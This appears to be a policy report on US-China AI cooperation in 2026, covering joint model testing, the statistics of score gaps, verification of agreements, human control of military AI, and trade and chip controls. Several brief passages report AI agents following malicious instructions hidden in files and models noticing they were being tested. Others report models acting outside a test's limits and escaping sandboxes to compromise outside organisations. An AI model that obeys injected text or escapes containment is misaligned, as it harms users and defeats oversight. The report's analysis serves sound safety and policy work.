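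*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, ISED, suggests that evaluators should by default explain a test's purpose, method, settings and uncertainty. But they should not publish questions about making weapons, working attack techniques, or the whole of a test set that developers could train on. They can describe how experts wrote and checked the weapons questions instead of publishing them. The paper says evaluators can share more sensitive findings with trusted bodies, such as the members of an international network of government AI institutes.

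China does not belong to that network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, despite China's importance in frontier AI. CAISI has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST.

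The network did not finish its first guidance on testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), until July 2026. The guidance covers automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers. It tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, check automated grades against human ones, and record every change they make to a prompt. It leaves out the tests that the US and Chinese governments probably care about most: tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person.

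The guidance is public, so Chinese testers can already read it, and a government exchange would have to offer something more. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes technical exchanges on testing for loss of control and on models that behave differently once they realise someone is testing them. He also asks how to build sandboxes (closed environments in which testers run a model) that a model can't escape.

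Sandboxes would be a good first subject because laboratories in both countries have had trouble with them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot among those that acted outside a test's intended limits this year. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July. Explaining why a sandbox failed reveals little about how to train a better model, though some details might be useful to hackers.

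James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, says in the same China Daily report that arms control is not the right model for these talks. He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and have too little data for it, and that standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that governments and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Chinese actors have used these rules to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after pushing those standards through the International Telecommunication Union. Bucknall and colleagues consider this the exception, and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

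### Two laboratories, one model

Two laboratories can use the same method and get different results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes found this in the network's first joint test, in October and November 2024. They all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so no company had to grant them special access.

One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer in different ways, and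 they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

A second test, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. The Americans scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. This time the gap came from the prompts, not from a mistake. The American team had spent longer improving its prompt and had asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions.

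The two scores measure different things. The American one is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British one to what it does for someone who types a plain request. If a Chinese and an American laboratory had published those numbers separately, each might have suspected the other of cheating. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but to choose how far to standardise the prompts according to the purpose of the test. In tests of hacking or weapons capabilities, each laboratory should probably be free to look for the best prompt, since a determined criminal would do the same.

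Testing AI agents jointly is harder. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, part of which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models, using simulated tools so that no real money or data moved. Some tasks asked openly for something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%.

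Seah and colleagues care more about the method than about these scores. Two other models also graded the agents, and their grades differed from the human graders' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. The models were mostly more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, including one that produced false identity data and then advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

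A US-Chinese test would face all of these difficulties, and both sides would need to run the model. Participants in the network's tests have not always all done so. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what in the network's three published exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test and graded answers in Kiswahili, but nothing in the published record shows that it ran a model. Canada, a much richer country, was in a similar position, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The United States did not take part in the agent test.

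Beijing would be unlikely to accept a role like Kenya's, and offering it one would be of little use. If one laboratory runs the model and the other grades the answers, nobody learns whether a second team would get the same answers. The two sides would do better to agree in writing on the tasks and scoring, download the same open-weight model, and each run all the tests on their own computers. They would then exchange their code and logs along with the scores.

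The first tasks could be easy and harmless, such as school mathematics problems. The network chose GSM8K, a set of such problems, to practise working together, knowing that it was too easy to show which good models were better. The officials could later move to harder but still harmless tasks, such as rewriting software, and only then decide whether to test hacking. Using one American and one Chinese model would give neither government reason to complain that the exercise was designed to embarrass it.

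### How large a gap matters

Even if both laboratories do everything correctly, their scores will differ a little by luck. Suppose that each runs 200 tasks on the same open-weight model, that each draws its tasks independently from the same large pool, and that the model's true pass rate is 80%. The standard error, the typical distance between a laboratory's score and the true rate, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points.

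The difference between two such scores varies more than either score does, because both contain luck:

√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4 percentage points.

By convention, a gap counts as evidence of a real difference only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or roughly 8 points here. If the laboratory in Shanghai reports 83% and the one in Maryland 77%, the 6-point gap is too small to count as evidence that they disagree. A newspaper could still easily report that a Chinese institute had rated the model more favourably than an American one.

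They have not shown that they agree either, since a real difference of four or five points could easily go unnoticed. To lower the threshold from 8 points to 4, each laboratory would need 800 tasks, because halving the error takes four times as many tasks. This is cheap for multiple-choice questions but expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

Rare failures need even more care. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 200 tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For a model that answers millions of questions a day, that result isn't very reassuring.

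The calculation assumes that the laboratories draw different tasks. If both use the same 200 tasks, an unusually hard batch lowers both scores, so a smaller gap between them may reflect more than chance. In that case they should compare the answers task by task.

The standard error also accounts only for chance. The network's teams could have run ten thousand mathematics problems and still disagreed, because one program would have kept misreading the answers. A standard should therefore require laboratories to publish both the uncertainty and the settings, but they do not yet routinely publish either. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics notes that common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a plausible range of 74% to 89%, so one that gets 87 right may be no better.

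### Passing on results and accepting them

A government gains little from receiving the other side's test results for an open-weight model, since it can run the tests itself. Reports would be most valuable for closed and unreleased models, but the receiving government cannot check those reports, and companies least want to discuss those models. Beijing could use a hacking score for an unreleased American model to estimate what to expect in a few months, and a list of the model's weaknesses could help Chinese hackers decide where to start.

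The sender could reveal less by reporting only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. This would hide the exact score, but reporting that a model had crossed a threshold for breaking into banks would still reveal quite a lot about its abilities. Based on what unofficial talks have achieved, Siddiqui and colleagues think the two governments could build an initial consensus on which dangers to test for and where the critical thresholds lie.

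The sender also should not choose which tests to report after seeing the results. A government that runs twenty tests and reports only the best three results can mislead without lying. This is harder if both sides fix the list of tests in advance and send every result, including failures.

A shared standard would also need a way to check that the company released the model it tested. Before a test, the company can compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who later computes the same fingerprint from the file on the company's servers knows that the weights are the same. The fingerprint does not cover filters and instructions outside that file, so a full record would have to list those separately.

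A more ambitious idea is to test a closed model without the tester seeing its weights or the developer seeing the questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early experiments suggest that a secure test environment can at least keep the test data private. If such environments worked well, CAISI could put private questions to an unreleased Chinese model, and a Chinese institute could do the same to an American one. Both sides would first have to believe that the environment had no hidden way to leak the weights or the questions.

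Mutual recognition goes furthest, because each country would accept the other's results without repeating the tests. The two countries have almost nothing to recognise at present, since the United States requires no test before release and no American government laboratory is likely to certify the political content that China's test covers. They could perhaps recognise each other's results on one part of the testing, such as whether an agent leaks passwords, for companies that sell to businesses in both countries.

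Aviation shows that this is possible between the two governments, within limits. Since 2017, American and Chinese regulators have had procedures for relying on each other's aircraft approvals. China still grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Recognition ordinarily saved work, but neither regulator gave up the right to decide for itself after a crash. An AI arrangement would need the same exception, though a government could abuse it to keep out a competitor's product.

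### Can either side check the other?

Sceptics in Washington and Beijing would object that the other side could lie about its tests. This hardly matters for the lower levels of sharing, because a tester who receives a method can try it out, and a laboratory that doubts a score for an open-weight model can run the test again. It matters more once governments exchange results on closed models, or promise that no company will release a powerful model untested. Each government would then want to know that the tests took place as described, that they covered the model on sale, and that nobody had left an important model off the list.

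Researchers have mostly studied the bigger problem of verifying limits on large-scale AI training or use, as in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Many of the same tools could be used to check a testing agreement, but some are poorly suited to it.

**Declarations** take the least effort. Each government would list its most capable models, their fingerprints, the tests and the results, and perhaps its large data centres. A declaration proves nothing by itself, and the easiest way to cheat is to leave something out. But it gives the other side specific claims to check against whatever else it learns, and a government caught making a false declaration cannot easily call it a misunderstanding.

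**Inspections** give more information. Inspectors could watch a test, compare fingerprints and rerun a few logged tasks chosen at random. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them.

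Inspections can expose sensitive details, because an inspector who comes to count chips also sees the locks, the cameras and the cooling system. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. An inspector of AI facilities might likewise carry only a device that both sides had taken apart beforehand, and that could report only whether two fingerprints matched. Open Skies also shows that such an arrangement may not last, since the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

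**Chip-based monitoring** would record how a data centre uses its AI chips, using a feature built into the chips or a device attached to them. It might reveal a training run larger than the government had declared, but it would not show whether anyone had tested the resulting model. It therefore suits limits on training better than a testing standard.

The technology is also immature. Bucknall and colleagues say a monitor would have to resist physical tampering or be backed by other checks, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Anyone who helps design it could build in a secret way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Beijing would have reason to distrust a monitor inside an American chip, so a separate device that works with any chip might be easier to accept.

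A government can gather **intelligence** without the other's permission. It can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, and it may learn from a spy or a defector what runs inside. But if it finds a violation this way, it may be unable to prove it without exposing its source. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors, or whether to stay in an agreement, than for settling a public dispute.

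### What several weak checks add up to

None of these methods has to be very good if a cheater must get past all of them. Suppose inspections, chip monitoring and intelligence each have a 30% chance of detecting a particular violation, and that the three work independently. The violation escapes each with a probability of 70%, so the chance that it escapes all three is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.

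Together they detect it about 66% of the time, more than twice as often as any one alone.

In practice the checks are seldom independent, because the same precaution can defeat several of them. A secret data centre is not on the inspectors' list, its chips have no monitors, and the government that built it has worked hard to hide it from satellites. If half of all violations happened at secret sites, where each check had a 5% chance of detecting a violation, and half at declared sites, where each had a 55% chance, the average for each check would still be 30%. But the three together would detect about 14% of violations at secret sites and 91% at declared ones, or 53% overall.

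Even 53% overstates the chance of discovery if the cheating government can choose the site. A government that understood these odds would always use a secret site, where the risk of discovery is 14%. The other side would improve its odds more by looking for hidden sites, for example by tracking chip sales, than by adding a fourth check at the declared ones.

Checks can also support one another. A satellite picture can show an inspector which building to visit, and an inspector's count of chips can show that some are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews and sets out six layers of verification, finds that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but have rarely explained how to combine them. It warns that a poor combination can create new vulnerabilities instead of covering existing ones.

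The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheater stands to gain. A Chinese or American company that exaggerates its safety test results gains a slightly better reputation, and a 50% chance of public exposure might well deter it. A government that secretly trains a far stronger model during an agreed pause could gain a lasting military advantage, and might accept that same risk. The weak checks available today could therefore support an exchange of test results long before they could support limits on training.

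The two governments could also study verification together before they have an agreement to verify. Bucknall and colleagues list verification among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, and point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. That experiment helped later progress on arms control. In an AI version, engineers from both countries could begin by building a monitor for one harmless model on one server, with a prize for whichever team managed to fool it.

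## Human control over military and nuclear decisions

Inspectors could count chips and compare fingerprints and still not know whether a person or a program will decide to fire a missile. The two countries have little more than their leaders' word that a person will decide. The leaders gave that word on nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 and, if Bessent is right, on military action in general in Shenzhen in 2026.

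### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, though this commits neither country to much. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, so the main development was that China had now made one too. Russia, which has more warheads than any of these countries, does not seem to have done so.

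The statement covers only the decision itself. Before a president decides, satellites and radars have to detect an attack, a person or a machine has to judge whether the signals are really missiles, and advisers have to present the options. AI could do all of this and leave the president a few minutes to say yes or no.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. But he had no power to launch anything, so a pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons would not have prevented the Soviets from replacing him with a machine.

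American policy has gone further than the Lima wording. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. China does not seem to have published a comparable rule for its warning systems.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the newer understanding on CNBC the day after the summit. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he put it in three different ways:

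- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, including where a supply drone lands. The second covers only major actions, but from start to finish. The third covers only the launch, so a commander could start an operation and leave the rest to machines. Reading a television interview this closely is a little unfair, but no treaty has been published.

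China's readout does not confirm any of the three. In the version Xinhua published, Xi's remark about human control does not mention armed forces. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had used almost the same words at the White House in September. The remark is therefore poor evidence that the presidents agreed on anything new in Shenzhen.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. AI would have fit naturally there, but the declaration does not mention it.

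Beijing's silence does not mean that it denies the agreement. The most likely explanation may be that the presidents agreed in conversation on a principle neither disputes, and Bessent then put it in his own words. Neither side has explained how the principle would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Eight seconds to approve a strike

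Suppose an AI system combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and proposes a strike on a truck it identifies as a missile launcher. An officer sees a photograph, a map and a confidence score of 94%, and approves the strike after eight seconds.

The strike complies with all three of Bessent's versions because a human was involved. But the officer could not have checked in eight seconds whether the radio signals came from the truck in the photograph, or who else was on the road. An officer who approves everything the system proposes can be blamed for the strikes but has no effect on which trucks are hit.

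More careful review takes more staff and time. Suppose the system makes 200 proposals a day and 10 are wrong. An officer who spends eight seconds on each can review them all in under half an hour but will probably miss most of the mistakes. Spending five minutes on each might catch half the mistakes, but it would take almost 17 hours, so it would require two or three officers and slow down strikes. The word "involved" doesn't require either country to add those officers or accept the delay.

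It would make more sense to judge human control by what evidence the officer could see and whether they could realistically refuse. A minimum decision time would not solve the problem, because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only a few seconds to fire back, and a mistake there usually wastes one interceptor.

"Major" is just as hard to define. Striking one truck sounds minor, but some Chinese launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear missiles. If the truck was one of those, Beijing might see the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. The size of an action is therefore a poor guide to its consequences. A hundred small strikes can also add up to a major operation.

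Other uses of AI fit the wording even less well:

- **Target selection.** If software picks 100 targets and a general signs the list, a human has approved the operation, but the software has made most of the choices.
- **Drone swarms.** A commander sends 50 drones to destroy any air defences they find in an area. A human launched the operation, as Bessent's third version requires. After that the drones choose their own targets, which his second version seems to forbid.
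- **Cyber operations.** An AI agent inside an enemy network may choose its next step faster than anyone could approve it. Intelligence agencies also do much of the hacking, so a government could deny that it was military action at all.

Specialists don't agree on the terms either. "Autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and people routinely confuse weapons that an operator supervises with weapons that operate alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Trump and Xi could both sincerely promise not to let AI be "autonomous" and mean different things by it.

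### What each country's own rules allow

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon does not ban such weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive does not apply to cyber tools.

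American officials have long said that "appropriate" is flexible and does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive is therefore looser than Bessent's first version. If the United States had promised to involve a human in every military decision, the Pentagon would have to tighten its rules.

So far the White House has pushed the other way. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. The deadline passed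 on 3 September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Faster approval would not necessarily reduce human control, since much of the delay in buying weapons is unrelated to who fires them.

CSIS sees a different gap and argues that the software that finds targets and directs forces to them should count as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for the officer with eight seconds because, if only the missile counts as the weapon, a reviewer can conclude that a human chose the target and may never ask how the software arrived at its proposal or presented the evidence.

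The Pentagon is reorganising itself to use more of these systems. On 30 September, six days after Trump and Xi met in Washington, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). On 30 November, 11 days after the Shenzhen summit, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

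China has published a diplomatic position on autonomous weapons but, apparently, no directive telling its own commanders what to do. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it divided these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it teaches itself abilities that its makers did not expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

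If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not switch off and that might kill their own troops. China can therefore support a ban on such weapons and still build nearly any drone it wants.

The table applies these rules to four cases.

| Case | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it | US directive (2023) | China's 2022 paper |
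|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves an AI-proposed strike in eight seconds | Complies | Allowed if the officer can exercise "appropriate" judgement | Acceptable |
| Commander launches a swarm that picks its own targets | Complies at launch, perhaps not afterwards | Allowed, usually after senior review | Acceptable if someone can recall it |
| AI agent shuts down a power grid on its own | Barred if it counts as "major" and "military" | Outside the directive | Outside the definition, which covers lethal weapons |
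| Self-teaching weapon that nobody can stop kills everyone in an area | Barred if "major" | Use would break the law of war | Unacceptable |

The two countries clearly agree only on the last case, which involves a weapon that neither is likely to want. In the first case, all three columns permit the eight-second approval, but only the American directive gives grounds to ask whether the officer had time to think.

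### Talking after something goes wrong

The September summit also produced an agreement between the US and Chinese militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described this kind of working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

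US and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for their annual working group on crisis communications. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks on the memorandum. The memorandum was probably still unsigned on 19 November, when Xi told Trump and Putin that their countries should "establish crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026).

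A memorandum could help where promises of human control have failed. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese coast guard ship near a disputed reef, the Chinese commander would have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered the attack. Over a working line, an American officer could explain that the boat had malfunctioned and that the others were turning back, and the commander could check whether they did. The civilian incident channel would be a poor substitute, because its staff can't order the boats home.

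However, the American officer has to know what happened, and someone who approved 200 strikes in half an hour may be unable to explain any one of them. The memorandum would also be of little use if Beijing kept up its habit of leaving military calls unanswered during political disputes. Neither Xinhua's announcement nor the American account of the November meeting mentions AI, so the memorandum may cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

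### Promises that nobody can check

Neither government can verify the other's pledge. Removing the human from a drone's decisions may take only a software update, and the drone looks the same afterwards. Whether such pledges are still worth anything depends a good deal on what a government would gain by breaking them.

The temptation to automate nuclear launch is fairly small, because presidents and party leaders don't generally want a machine to make the most important decision they could ever face. A pledge can still help, because an official who objects to a plan for automatic launch can quote the president's own promise. It may also reassure the other side a little. A government that believes its rival has automated its missiles has a reason to shorten its own response time, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. This is presumably part of why MacCarthy and Schonander admire the Lima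 statement, which each country could keep for its own reasons.

Governments can still be tempted to automate parts of a nuclear launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership. A few duty officers in a bunker were part of the process, so Moscow could have said the system was under human control. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so other countries could not be deterred by it or object to it.

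The record of general declarations is not encouraging either. The leaders in Shenzhen reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia had already endorsed that sentence in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), less than two months before it invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since, but it would be hard to credit the statement for that. After the summit Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the new declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the same report, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, called the nuclear sentence positive but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

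The incentive to break the pledge is much stronger on a conventional battlefield. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs a human's approval must turn back or wait, while one that chooses its own targets can carry on. Each side would also suspect the other of having already switched to autonomous drones. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weakest in a long conventional war, where it would apply most often.

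Either government could still make the understanding binding on its own forces without waiting for the other. The Pentagon now has to review Directive 3000.09 every year, and it could use the next review to specify what an officer must be able to see and refuse before a strike counts as a human decision.

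## Tariffs, rare earths and chips: how trade affects the talks

A tariff dispute could end the AI talks even if both governments keep their promises about weapons. Bessent and He Lifeng, who prepare the AI dialogue, also negotiate on trade, and the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The US also restricts Chinese companies' access to the chips they use to build AI models, and China has complained about these restrictions since Geneva.

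### What the truce suspends

Under the truce, which is not a treaty, each government suspended some of its own tariffs and restrictions after Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. Either can restore its measures by issuing a notice or letting the suspension expire. The truce would have ended on 10 November 2026, but Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September after meeting He, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

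Each side then had to extend its own measures one by one. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the Chinese measures. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) covers the American export controls, while Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) and IANS's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026) cover the other American measures.

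| Suspended by | Measure | Until |
|---|---|---|
| China | An extra 24% tariff on American goods (a further 10% still applies) | 10 January |
| China | Export controls on certain critical minerals and related technology | 10 January |
| China | Restrictions on 11 American firms on its "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list | 10 January |
| China | Port fees on ships linked to the United States | 10 January |
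| United States | Fees on ships linked to Chinese shipbuilding, and extra duties on Chinese port cranes | 9 January |
| United States | Extra tariffs on 178 categories of Chinese goods | 9 January |
| United States | Wider export controls that would reach the affiliates of blacklisted companies | Extended in November |

If the truce lapsed, the extra Chinese duty on $1 million of American machinery would rise from $100,000 to $340,000.

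The American side of the bargain has changed since Busan. Courts struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and the administration has repeatedly said it will replace them with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. When China extended its own suspensions on 9 November, its tariff commission mentioned this plan and said it would adjust its countermeasures "in light of developments".

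About a week after the Shenzhen summit, Washington proposed new Section 301 tariffs that would raise duties on China and 13 other economies by 15 to 20 per cent, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). If they take effect, Beijing could bring back its 24 per cent tariff before 10 January.

The September texts don't make the AI dialogue depend on the truce, but a lapse in the truce would still affect the dialogue, mainly because the same people run both. Bessent and He would have to spend their time on tariffs, under pressure from importers and investors to reach a deal, and could easily postpone a comparison of testing methods. Beijing might also stop the dialogue on purpose, since cancelling a meeting is an easy way to show displeasure. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

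The arrangement also has an advantage, because every trade deadline brings Bessent and He together and gives them a chance to discuss AI. A dialogue between CAISI and the Chinese internet regulator would probably get less of the presidents' attention, but it would be more likely to continue after a tariff increase.

### What each side thinks it is owed

The Board of Trade is supposed to make part of the truce more durable, starting with goods that neither country considers sensitive. Each government has recommended lower tariffs on $30 billion of trade. AsiaOne's *China, US agree tariff cuts on $76b of goods* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that China would cut duties on American corn, wheat, meat, dairy products, seafood, wood, cosmetics and medical devices. The United States would cut them on toasters, bed linen, toys, fireworks, Christmas lights and children's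 car seats.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said China's cuts would improve access for about 30% of American exports to China. China sells much more to the United States than it buys, so the same $30 billion is a smaller share of its exports.

The governments have not cut these tariffs yet, though some headlines suggest they have. In September, Beijing said it had agreed on a $30 billion arrangement, according to CP24's *China, U.S. agree to US$30B tariff cut, AI dialog during Xi visit* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported only an agreement to discuss one. Trump's officials said before the Shenzhen summit that it would not produce a Board of Trade agreement, and the decision is now left to the Miami meeting.

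Washington also tracks whether China is meeting its purchase commitments. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), Bessent said in September that Beijing was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans a year but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. China's tariff list looks designed to help with the second pledge, since it covers many farm products but not soybeans.

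Rare earths are a harder problem. China refines most of the world's supply of these 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors. Beijing began requiring export licences for certain rare earths in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, and greatly widened the controls that October. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the October measures also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

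The truce suspended the October expansion, but China apparently kept its April licensing system. That would explain why its rare-earth exports were still about 50% below their earlier level in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. American officials were still complaining of short deliveries in September. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the White House said then that it was working with Beijing to return shipments to "appropriate levels", a phrase that sets no numerical target.

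Export licensing makes a trade truce hard to police. A Chinese official who wants to put pressure on Washington can take an extra month over each rare earth application without breaking any published promise, and an American official can do the same with chips. The other side sees deliveries fall but can't easily tell whether the cause is policy, paperwork or weak demand.

### Which chips China may buy

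The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has administered export controls on AI chips since October 2022. It normally refuses licences to sell the best chips to China, a policy called "presumption of denial". In January 2026 it moved somewhat weaker chips to case-by-case review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the dividing line at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Memory speed is how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory.

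Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The H200's memory moves 4,800 gigabytes a second, so the chip is below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, is well above both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 is therefore the best Nvidia chip that China can realistically buy, and Bessent has called it the most advanced chip available to China under licence. BIS also names the MI325X, from Nvidia's rival AMD, as eligible.

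Being under the limits only gets an application considered. To sell H200s to a company in China, the exporter also has to meet several conditions:

1. It certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
2. It keeps total shipments of that chip to China and Macau at or below 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
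3. It shows that the buyer has secure premises and checks its own customers, and it names any remote users based in China or several other countries.
4. It has an independent American laboratory confirm, in the United States, that the chips perform as the application claims. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the licence. The US government takes 25% of the revenue under a separate part of the deal.

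In May Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, The Next Web reported. Under the 50% rule, Nvidia could deliver the full total of about 750,000 only if it had shipped 1.5 million to American customers.

That ceiling has not mattered so far. None of the cleared buyers had received a chip by the end of the Beijing summit, and on 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry and were probably many years behind.

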